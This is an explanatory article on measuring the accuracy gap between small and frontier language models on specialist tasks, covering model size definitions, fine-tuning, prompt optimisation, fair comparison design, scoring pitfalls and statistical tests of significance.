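# The accuracy gap between small and frontier language models on specialist tasks, and how it is measured

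## What counts as a small model, a frontier model and a specialist task?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude run in data centres, and their developers sell access over the internet. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Small language models are the same kind of program but can run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. Frontier models have a clear lead in general ability, but on a narrow specialist task, such as extracting the parties and dates from a thousand contracts, that lead may shrink a great deal or disappear.

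People usually choose a small model because it costs less to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from Nvidia, Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues (2025) estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They concede that the saving could shrink because a provider with one big model and many customers keeps its machines busier than a firm that runs its own small model. A small model can also run on the user's own device, where it answers without the delay of contacting a server, works offline, and lets a hospital or law firm keep its files on site.

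### Parameters, total and active

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit real text well. To predict the next token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, combines them with the parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Model size is usually measured in parameters, so a "7B" model has 7 billion. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or even trillions, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models.

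In a dense model, every parameter is used to produce every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, in which the developer splits parts of the network into parallel blocks and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters active for each token. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, has 744 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active. The memory a model needs depends on the total, because the router may pick any block for the next token. The active count sets the amount of arithmetic per token, and therefore much of the model's speed.

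Neither a model's total parameter count nor its active count predicts accuracy by itself. The research group Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models do better than dense models with the same active count and worse than dense models with the same total. In *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that the dense model Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines a suite of tests. A sibling model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, also scored 42, and one with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 37.

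Factual recall seems to depend more on a model's total number of parameters than on how many it uses per token. On the firm's recall test, where a score below zero means more wrong answers than right ones, the 27B model scored −42. A model from the same family with 397 billion parameters scored −30, although it uses only 17 billion of them per token.

### How small is small?

Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. They count every other language model as large. As of 2025, they say, most models under 10 billion parameters would qualify as small. Suvarna and colleagues adopt the same definition and still set the threshold at 10 billion parameters in 2026.

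Epoch AI starts from a more generous device, the best gaming card on the market, and arrives at 40 billion. Its calculation has three parts:

memory needed = parameters + working memory for the text + overhead

Nvidia's RTX 5090 card has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Epoch AI sets aside 6.6 gibibytes for text, assuming 8,000 tokens, and 2 for overhead. The remaining 21 or so can hold roughly 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each (a compressed format explained below). The limit for the previous card, the RTX 4090, is 28 billion. These limits fall if the model has to hold more text. Epoch AI points out that models which reason at length can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would take 15 gibibytes and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090. Epoch AI's estimate that small models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months is based on the higher limits of 28 and 40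 billion.

Other papers set a lower limit. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets it at 7 billion parameters, which it considers the practical limit for running a model locally. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) uses "small" only for models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) finds no consensus. Some researchers want fewer than 1 billion parameters, so that the model fits on a phone with about 6 gigabytes of memory, and others accept 10 billion. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) sets no threshold and calls a model small relative to whichever model it is compared with.

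The choice matters because the best model under a high ceiling is a good deal better than the best model under a low one. Artificial Analysis publishes two lists that show how much, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. Both use its Progress Index, an estimate of general ability drawn from the firm's many tests. In late November 2026 the leaders were:

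| Ceiling on total parameters | Highest-scoring model | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 242 |
| 10 billion | K2 Horizon 7B | 263 |
| 40 billion | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 |

Changing only the definition of a small model changes the gap on this index. Lowering the ceiling from 40 billion parameters to 10 billion widens the gap by 43 points, and lowering it to 4 billion widens it by 64 points. These increases are the same whatever the best frontier model scores.

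Counting active parameters instead of total parameters would change the table again. In early December, the firm's German-language list, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, had a new joint leader at 300 points, Qwen4 35B A3B. It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. By active parameters, it would count as a model under 10 billion, and the difference between the two ceilings would disappear. But it still needs the memory of a 35-billion-parameter model, so a definition based on consumer devices has to use the total.

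### Frontier models, and models of unknown size

Suvarna and colleagues describe a frontier model as one of the most capable available, with results at or near the best on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The models that meet this description change over time. A frontier model of early 2025 is now ordinary, so a small model that matches it has not caught up with today's frontier models.

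Even within one month, researchers can choose different models to represent the frontier. Suvarna and colleagues used GLM-5.2 in their experiments because they could download it and run it under the same conditions as the small models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work, it solved 62.3% of tasks at the first attempt, while the best systems on the public leaderboard reached 87.4%. The software around the models may explain part of that difference, but a gap measured against GLM-5.2 will be smaller than one measured against the best leaderboard systems.

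Commercial developers often don't disclose their models' parameter counts. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, the parameter column is blank for every entry except the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 1.8 trillion. It is blank even for OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, whose names suggest they are small. Artificial Analysis restricts the size chart in its *Comparison of Models* to models whose parameter counts are public. A study that compares a cheap commercial model with an expensive one is therefore comparing models by price. The cheap one may or may not be small, and people outside the company can't run it on their own computers to find out.

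An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and many are enormous. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Artificial Analysis lists a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion. Names can also mislead. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Inkling Small, another open-weight model, has 276 billion parameters, about seven times the highest limit for a small model given above. An "open model" that matches a commercial one in a headline may therefore be too large to run on a laptop.

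### What makes a task specialist

A specialist task has a fixed domain, a known form of answer, and examples that someone can collect, all of which open-ended conversation lacks. Because the domain is fixed, a model can do well without most general knowledge. A known form of answer makes grading easier. It also suits software that calls a model thousands of times a day and breaks if a reply is in an unexpected format. Belcak and colleagues emphasize that a model trained to produce one format consistently is more useful in such a system than one that can produce many.

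Belcak and colleagues suggest collecting examples for a small model's further training by recording the requests an existing system sends to a large model, along with the replies, and then removing personal data. As a rule of thumb, they consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough to train the small model for the job.

Four types of task recur in the comparisons. Extraction means pulling stated facts out of a text. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) examines one form of it, relation extraction, in general and literary texts. Given "Ada's brother Tom moved to Leeds", a model doing relation extraction should return that Ada and Tom are siblings and that Tom lives in Leeds. Classification means choosing from a fixed set of labels. The example in *Exstill* is a guard model, which labels each message sent to a chatbot, for instance as safe or harmful.

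In expert question answering, the model has to supply knowledge or reasoning that the prompt does not contain. In HealthBench Professional, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs, the model writes a reply to each of 525 health conversations. The form of the answer is less fixed here, since two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and graders work from a list of criteria.

Multi-step tasks differ most from answering a single question. In the terminal tasks that Suvarna and colleagues study, a model must configure a system or repair a program by typing commands, reading the output and choosing the next command. The result is then checked automatically. The best models under 10 billion parameters complete 28.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 87.4% for the leading frontier systems.

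### Ways to prompt, train and shrink a model

The simplest way to use a model is zero-shot prompting, in which the user describes the task without giving any worked examples. Artificial Analysis prompts every model this way in its tests. In few-shot prompting, the user adds a few worked examples to the instructions. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

Fine-tuning changes them. The developer takes a finished model and continues its training on examples of one task or domain. Doing this to every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Suppose one layer of the model holds a square table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns.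 The layer then uses

*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers between them, 1/256 of the original. Once training is over, the developer can add *BA* into *W* for good, and the model ends up exactly the size it was before, as the measurements in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* confirm. Belcak and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning a small model at a few hours on a graphics processor.

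In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, instead of on examples written by people. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a family of small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on text generated by its much larger R1 model.

Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Models commonly use 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 gigabytes. With 4-bit storage, which Epoch AI estimates at 0.54 bytes per parameter including overhead, the same model takes about 15 gigabytes. Artificial Analysis reports that quantization lets a model of this size run on a MacBook, while the full version needs a data-centre card. The parameters become less precise, and Epoch AI warns that compressing them much further tends to reduce output quality.

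### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. It suits tasks with one correct answer per item, but a useless model can score highly when one answer is rare. If 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a guard model that labels every message safe is 98% accurate but detects none of the harmful ones.

Extraction has a further difficulty, because the number of answers is not known in advance. A model can return too many facts or too few, and the two errors pull in opposite directions. Researchers therefore measure precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 combines them:

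F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model should extract 10 facts from a contract, and it returns 8 answers, of which 6 are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

When precision and recall differ, F1 is lower than their ordinary average. A model that returned a single correct fact from the same contract would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55, which looks respectable even though the model missed nine of the ten facts.

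## How is a fair comparison set up?

An F1 of 0.67 is hard to interpret without a second model's score for comparison. That second score depends on the researcher's choices: which frontier model and test to use, whether to train either model for the task, how to word the prompts, how long to let the models reason, and how to score their replies. Any of these choices can shift the gap by a few points, and some have reversed it.

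### Which frontier model?

A commercial model's name is not enough to identify it, because a provider can change the model behind the name. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, the relation-extraction study, collected replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early April 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers. The study did not log which provider or model snapshot answered each request, and it recommends that others do. It did release the replies, so anyone can check the marking even if nobody can repeat the test exactly.

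A more serious fault is to compare the small model with one that is presented as a frontier model but isn't. That model may be out of date, a cheaper model from the same family as a better one, or large but not among the most capable.

Comparisons very often use an out-of-date frontier model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one on the market at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this scale. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, from 2024.

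The size of that lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. The lag stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

Slow journals only partly explain why published studies test outdated models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, looked at journal articles that came out after the developer had replaced the model they tested. In 80.6% of them, the replacement was already available when the journal received the manuscript. By mid-2026, medical studies were being published an average of 6.08 quarters, or about a year and a half, after the release of the newest model family they named, according to *The widening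 evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). However, a newer model is not always better at a given task.

A cheaper sibling can change the verdict even when it is recent. Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to grade school essays against scoring criteria that it had not met in training. Its F1, averaged over the possible grades, was about 0.43. Without any training for the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.41 and the full GPT-5 scored 0.45. With only GPT-5-mini in the study, the small model would have had a clean win. (On plain accuracy, the version with the best F1 lost to both, with 47% against 49% and 53%.)

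The third kind of weak baseline is a model known only to be large. *Exstill* cites a tool-selection study in which a trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed one with 402 billion parameters. The larger model's parameter count is not evidence that it was among the best models available.

All three faults make the gap between small and frontier models look smaller than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor audited evaluations of every kind, so it is less clear how often the faults occur in comparisons of this kind.

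### Which test set?

Both models should answer the same questions, and nobody should have used those questions to train a model or improve a prompt. Researchers usually divide the examples into a training set for tuning, a validation set for choosing between versions of a model or prompt, and a held-out test set for the final score.

When data is scarce, the same examples may be used for both tuning and testing. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) had only 56 examples for one task, turning business questions into structured database queries. They used all 56 as the test set, but also used 47 of them for training and 7 for validation, so the prompts were tuned on questions that counted towards the final score. Their other company datasets had separate splits.

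In the essay-grading study, the small model had a subtler form of access. It reached 0.43 only when it was trained on the test essays themselves, with teachers' grades for other criteria. The researchers chose this design deliberately, and a school might well have such grades. When the researchers kept the test essays out of training, the best version scored 0.403, slightly below GPT-5-mini. Test questions can also leak into a model's original training data. A later section covers this problem, known as contamination.

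### Four comparisons that answer different questions

The choice that affects the result most is usually how each model is prepared. Take an invented case in which a small model scores 60 without tuning and 90 after it, while a large model scores 80 without tuning and 93 after it. Suppose also that a good prompt with worked examples, but no tuning, brings the large model to 86. The same two models then give four different results:

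| Comparison | Small | Large | Small model's lead | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both untuned | 60 | 80 | −20 | Which model is better as supplied |
| Tuned small, zero-shot large | 90 | 80 | +10 | Whether training a small model beats a plain request to a large one |
| Tuned small, carefully prompted large | 90 | 86 | +4 | Whether it still wins once someone has worked on the large model's prompt |
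| Both tuned | 90 | 93 | −3 | Whether size still helps after equal preparation |

The small model's 10-point win over the zero-shot large model combines two effects:

tuned small − untuned large = (tuned small − untuned small) + (untuned small − untuned large)

10 = 30 − 20

Training adds 30 points to the small model's score and its smaller size takes away 20, so it beats the large model by 10. A headline that reports only this win omits that the large model had no training for the task. With the same training, the large model gains 13 points and beats the small one by 3.

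The size effect in this example is 20 points between the untuned models and 3 points between the tuned ones, because training helped the small model more. This pattern is plausible on a narrow task, where the large model starts closer to the maximum score and has less room to improve. A 3-point loss may be acceptable in exchange for a much cheaper system, but measuring that loss requires tuning both models.

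Few published studies report all four scores. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) reports them for three versions of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The smallest version scored 48.5% with prompting and 82.0% after tuning, and the largest scored 53.5% and 87.0%. Tuning raised the smallest model's score by 33.5 points, which more than offset the largest model's 5-point lead when both were prompted. The tuned smallest model therefore beat the prompted largest one by 28.5 points, but it lost by 5 points when both were tuned.

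The arithmetic closely matches the invented case, but the evidence is weak. Guessing would score about 50% on this task, so the prompted models could barely do the task, and even the largest GPT-2 in the study is very small by current standards.

The essay-grading study is much closer to current practice, and it has three of the four scores. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.22 to 0.43 with training, while GPT-5 scored 0.45 without it. The missing score is for GPT-5 with training, so the results can't show how far ahead it would be if both models were trained the same way.

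### When an unequal comparison is reasonable

Researchers can justify comparing a tuned small model with an untuned large one because many buyers face that choice. A hospital with a few thousand labelled records can tune a small model on its own machines, while the alternative may be a commercial service whose parameters it can't change. The hospital wants to know which of the two will make fewer mistakes, and a tuned version of the commercial model is irrelevant to that decision if nobody will sell it one.

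The defence is weaker when the large model gets only a bare zero-shot prompt, because the buyer could easily do better. The labelled records that trained the small model can also supply worked examples for the large model's prompt, or guide software that searches for a better prompt. Such a search need not cost much. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) spent around $800 on 141 searches and 24 baseline tests across eight models. For a buyer, the most useful comparison is therefore usually with a carefully prompted large model.

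If a small model trained for a task beats a zero-shot large model, the result shows that the small model, with that training data, was more accurate than the large one with that prompt, on material like the test set. It doesn't show that the small model is equally capable, or that it would still win if the large model had a better prompt. The result also doesn't carry over to a related task, where the small model would need new training and the large one might only need a new instruction.

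### The medical models of 2024

A well-known example of how preparation can decide a result comes from medicine. By 2024, developers had released many "medical" language models, made by further training general models on medical text such as journal articles. The developers typically reported that the extra training improved performance on medical questions.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medically adapted models with the general models they came from. The two models in each pair had the same architecture and size, between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the study isolates the effect of medical training. It did not compare small models with frontier models, but the same problem of unequal treatment arises in both kinds of comparison.

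The test consisted of 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model and question set, the researchers tried 110 prompts, combining 11 formats with 10 selections of three worked examples. For the final test, they used the prompt that scored best on validation questions. They counted a medical model as the winner only if its lead was too large for chance to easily explain, using the kind of statistical test described in the next section. They then repeated the comparison with both the medical model and its general counterpart using a prompt chosen only for the medical model.

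| Prompt chosen for | Worked examples | Statistical test | Medical model wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 3 | Yes | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Medical model only | 3 | Yes | 24.3% | 63.6% | 12.1% |
| Each model | 0 | Yes | 9.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Medical model only | 0 | No | 70.5% | about 0% | about 29.5% |

(Some of these figures are averages of the rates that the paper lists model by model: the whole second row, and the ties and losses in the third.)

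With three worked examples, the one-sided prompt doubled the medical models' wins and cut their losses by two thirds. With no worked examples, using the one-sided prompt and omitting the statistical test together raised the win rate from 9.4% to 70.5% for the same models on the same questions. Ties disappear without the test because even a tiny difference in accuracy counts as a win or a loss.

The prompts chosen for two models could differ very little. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, an extended version of the study, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) print the formats chosen for the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B and its general counterpart on one set of questions. Apart from the choice of worked examples, the formats differ mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Clinical-Camel's format used asterisks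 and an equals sign, and the general model's used hash marks and a colon. Across the knowledge tests, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons when each model had its own prompt, and 54.5% when both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel.

The extended version also adds a comparison in which the researchers tuned both models in each pair on the task, using LoRA. On exam-style questions of medical knowledge, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons, tied 46.2% and lost none, but their average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On questions about real clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Medical training had therefore given the models a small advantage on the exam-style questions and almost none on the clinical notes.

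Later work has changed part of the 2024 conclusions. *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical tests, finds that newer medical models beat their base models on most of its datasets. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in that comparison, so a medical model can improve on its base and still score below a newer general model of similar size.

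The benefit of medical training also depends on what the task supplies. *MedMeta* (2026) tests whether models can write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. MedGemma and the general model Gemma did not differ significantly when they were given the source documents. When they had to rely on what they had learned in training, model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher. So the claim that medical training rarely helps no longer holds for newer models. The finding about one-sided prompts doesn't depend on the medical models of 2024. Other researchers have since found the same effect in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows that giving one embedding model its best prompt and the others their defaults is enough to change the ranking.

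### Optimising the prompt for every model

Jeong and colleagues picked from a fixed list of formats. Software can now also write the prompts. Typically, a language model writes a new instruction based on some of the tested model's mistakes, and the software keeps it if the score on the validation set goes up. The software repeats this for a set number of rounds, separately for each model under test.

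Sadjoli and colleagues applied this to five models from 2024, three commercial and two open-weight. One task was to extract data from delivery notes. With the original prompt, the open model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 76.9 (out of 100) and one of the commercial models had 24.6, partly because it filled in "null" where it should have given a value. After optimisation, the scores were 79.4 and 73.1, which reduced the gap from 52 points to 6.

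The small model still led after the prompt was changed, though its lead over the best commercial model fell from 7.7 points to 6.3. The drop was small because another commercial model had already scored 69.2 with the original prompt. A study that included only the badly prompted model would have greatly exaggerated the small model's lead.

Optimisation can also favour the small model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised a small model's score from 81.3% to 93.0% and a commercial model's from 85.0% to 89.7%, which put the small model ahead.

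Over all eight tasks, the rankings before and after optimisation had little in common. Sadjoli and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.23, which for five models means that roughly four of the ten possible pairs changed places. However, they ran each optimisation only once, and their results table gives the same optimised scores for two different tests, apparently by mistake. Leaving out the test with the doubtful scores lowers the average only to 0.21.

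Two other studies had similar results. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models, from Qwen3 4B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using the best prompt raised accuracy by 6% on average and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks, and the smaller open models gained more. The problem seems to persist with newer models. In the chess study, which tested models from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor and finished above both.

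*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. A typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart, about seven times as much. Models in the middle of the table moved by up to seven places, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart. A shared prompt is therefore unlikely to create a very large gap, unless one model misreads the instructions as badly as the commercial model did with the delivery notes. But it can easily create or erase a gap of two or three points, and many claims of parity rest on gaps of that size.

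An average score can also stay nearly the same when many individual answers change. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a new prompt changed the total on a legal test of about 48 questions by only one correct answer, although 13 to 17 answers switched between right and wrong.

### How much may each model reason?

Many current models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off or set how much the model reasons. More reasoning tends to help on hard questions, but it takes longer and costs more. Comparing a small model that reasons at length with a frontier model that has reasoning switched off is as unfair as comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

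Readers often can't tell whether a model was tested with reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of papers testing a reasoning-capable model mentioned this, counting only papers whose full text they could check. A limit on reply length can also restrict reasoning. In the relation-extraction study, the frontier models could write at most 64 tokens per reply, which is enough to name a relation but leaves almost no room to reason first.

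Researchers can use at least three defensible rules for comparing models, and the choice can change which model scores higher. They can let each model use its best setting, which measures what the models are able to do. They can give both models the same token limit. Or they can give both the same budget in money, which suits a buyer. The last two rules can set very different conditions, because a small model that costs a tenth as much per token can write ten times as many tokens for the same money.

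Prompt optimisation complicates the comparison further, because a better prompt may work partly by making the model write more. In the chess study, the optimised prompts raised the cost of testing for every model but one. A fair report therefore gives the cost or the number of tokens alongside the accuracy.

### How are answers read and scored?

A program usually does the marking, and it first has to find the answer in each reply. This step, called parsing, can fail even when the reply is correct. Sadjoli and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, where their program took the last number in the reply as the answer. The problem asked how many trees a man had left after ten years. The 8-billion-parameter model correctly calculated 91 and ended by stating that Tom had 91 trees left after 10 years. The program took 10 as the answer and marked the reply wrong.

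On the database task, another model produced valid structured output with an explanation around it. The marking program couldn't process the extra text and gave the reply zero. With an optimised prompt that asked for the structured output alone, the same model scored 60% on that question.

Whether it is fair to mark a correct answer wrong because of its format depends on what the test is for. Such an answer is a failure for a company that feeds replies straight into other software, but marking it wrong is a measurement error if the aim is to find out what a model knows. Tuned small models have an advantage because training teaches them the expected format along with the task, while an untuned frontier model has only the prompt to go on. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy from training may therefore come from better formatting.

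For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid parsing the model's reply by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters and taking the most likely one. Jeong and colleagues ran their tests both ways. When the models wrote free text, the researchers marked ambiguous replies wrong, and with three worked examples the medical models lost 38.2% of comparisons. When the models could only choose a letter, the losses fell to 14.7% and most comparisons were ties. Many of the losses therefore seem to have come from how the medical models replied rather than what they knew. However, restricting the model to a letter rules out reasoning before the answer, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

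Some requests produce no usable answer because the reply is empty, the model refuses, or the connection fails. Suppose a model answers 855 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives no usable answer to 50. Its accuracy is 85.5% if the researcher counts those 50 as errors and 90.0% if the researcher leaves them out. That 4.5-point difference is larger than many reported gaps.

In the relation-extraction study, failed and empty replies from the frontier models counted as errors. This is reasonable from a user's point of view, since a missing answer doesn't help them. But a small model on the researcher's own machine doesn't need a network connection, so the rule can penalise only the frontier models for connection faults unrelated to the model itself. Repeating requests that failed for technical reasons, and counting only a model's own empty replies and refusals as errors, would be fairer.

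### What a paper must report

Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test a named model on an applied task. Current practice is a long way from it. Among the full texts they could assess, 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied to the model in question. For a comparison between a small model and a frontier model, a reader needs at least the following:

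- the exact version of each model, the provider, the dates of the test, and the strongest model available at that time;
- the size of the test set, and which examples the researchers used for training and for choosing prompts;
- how they tuned each model, on how many examples, and the small model's score before tuning;
- the full prompt for each model, and how many alternatives they tried for each;
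- the reasoning setting, the limit on output, any tools, and the cost per answer;
- the rule for reading answers, and the share of each model's replies that it could not read;
- the treatment of refusals, empty replies and technical failures;
- the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores.

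## How is the size of the gap expressed, and when is it more than noise?

Suppose a large model and a small one take the same fair test of 500 questions. The large model gets 440 right (88%) and the small one 425 (85%). You could describe this result as a gap of 3 percentage points, or say that the small model makes 25% more errors (75 instead of 60), which sounds much worse. On a test this short, some or all of the gap could be luck.

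Question by question, the invented results look like this:

| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 400 | 40 |
| Large model wrong | 25 | 35 |

### Five measures of the same gap

In the formulas below, *L* is the large model's accuracy and *S* is the small model's. *S₀* is the small model's accuracy before tuning, which is 76% here.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
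|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy | *L* − *S* | 3 points |
| Relative difference | (*L* − *S*) / *L* | 3.4% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − *S*) / (1 − *L*) | 1.25 |
| Gap recovered | (*S* − *S₀*) / (*L* − *S₀*) | 75% |
| Win-or-tie rate | (small model's wins + ties) / questions | 92% |

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in accuracy in percentage points, but a 3-point gap can matter a little or a lot depending on the scores. If the large model scored 30% and the small one 27%, the small model would make only about 4% more errors. If they scored 99% and 96%, it would make four times as many errors.

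A relative difference depends on what the researcher divides by. The gap is 3.4% of the large model's accuracy, so a press release could say that the small model "retains 97%" of that accuracy. This sounds better than it is, because random guessing on four-option questions would retain 28%. Dividing by the large model's errors shows that the small model makes 25% more errors, while dividing by the small model's errors shows that the large model makes 20% fewer.

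The ratio of error rates suits a buyer who pays someone to correct every mistake. It doesn't show how common mistakes are, since a ratio of 2 could mean only two errors per thousand against one. Faults in the answer key can also distort it. If 20 of the 500 questions had a wrong official answer and both models lost marks on all of them, the true error counts would be 55 and 40, and the ratio would be 1.38 instead of 1.25.

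Gap recovered comes from research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits Burns and colleagues with introducing the formula in 2023. The result depends heavily on the starting score. If a better prompt had raised the untuned small model to 82%, the same tuned model would have recovered only half of the gap. The measure also does not work when the lower reference model outscores the upper one, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in those cases.

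A win-or-tie rate of 92% can make the small model look closer to the large one than it is. The large model's own rate is 95%, and both rates are high because most questions are ties, including 35 that both models got wrong. Without the ties, the small model wins 25 of 65 questions, or 38%.

Win rates are more common for long answers, where a person or a model judge picks the better of two replies. *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026), for example, reports how often a judge preferred a tuned model's answer to that of a larger untuned model. A win rate counts a slightly clearer sentence and a corrected dangerous mistake as one win each. (Researchers also express the gap as months of lag, which a later section covers.)

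### How much of the gap could be luck?

The 500 questions are a sample of all the similar questions a user might ask, and a different 500 would have given different scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers nearly always care about generalized accuracy, because their own questions won't be in the test.

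The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the test with many fresh sets of questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. The simplest one treats the two scores as independent:

standard error = √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n* + *S*(1 − *S*)/*n*) = √(0.88 × 0.12/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) ≈ 2.2 points

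The interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the small model could be anywhere from about 7 points behind to about 1 point ahead.

But the scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. If the test happened to contain many easy questions, both scores went up. A paired analysis removes this shared luck by working with the difference on each question. With *b* = 40 questions that only the large model got right and *c* = 25 that only the small one did:

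standard error = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²)/*n*) = √((0.13 − 0.0009)/500) ≈ 1.6 points

The interval shrinks to between −0.1 and 6.1 points, without a single extra question. Miller recommends the paired version wherever it is practicable.

Calculating the paired standard error requires the results for each question, which many papers don't release. Without them, the standard error of a single model's score can serve as an estimate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two were usually close across a very large number of model pairs. In the example, the estimate would be √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or 1.6 points, which is almost exactly the paired standard error.

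McNemar's test, from 1947, asks a yes-or-no question of the same data. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain why only the disagreements count. If the models were equally good, each of the 65 disagreements would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 15² / 65 ≈ 3.5

and it would have to exceed 3.84 for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. An exact calculation gives a probability (the p-value) of about 8% for a split at least this uneven in either direction.

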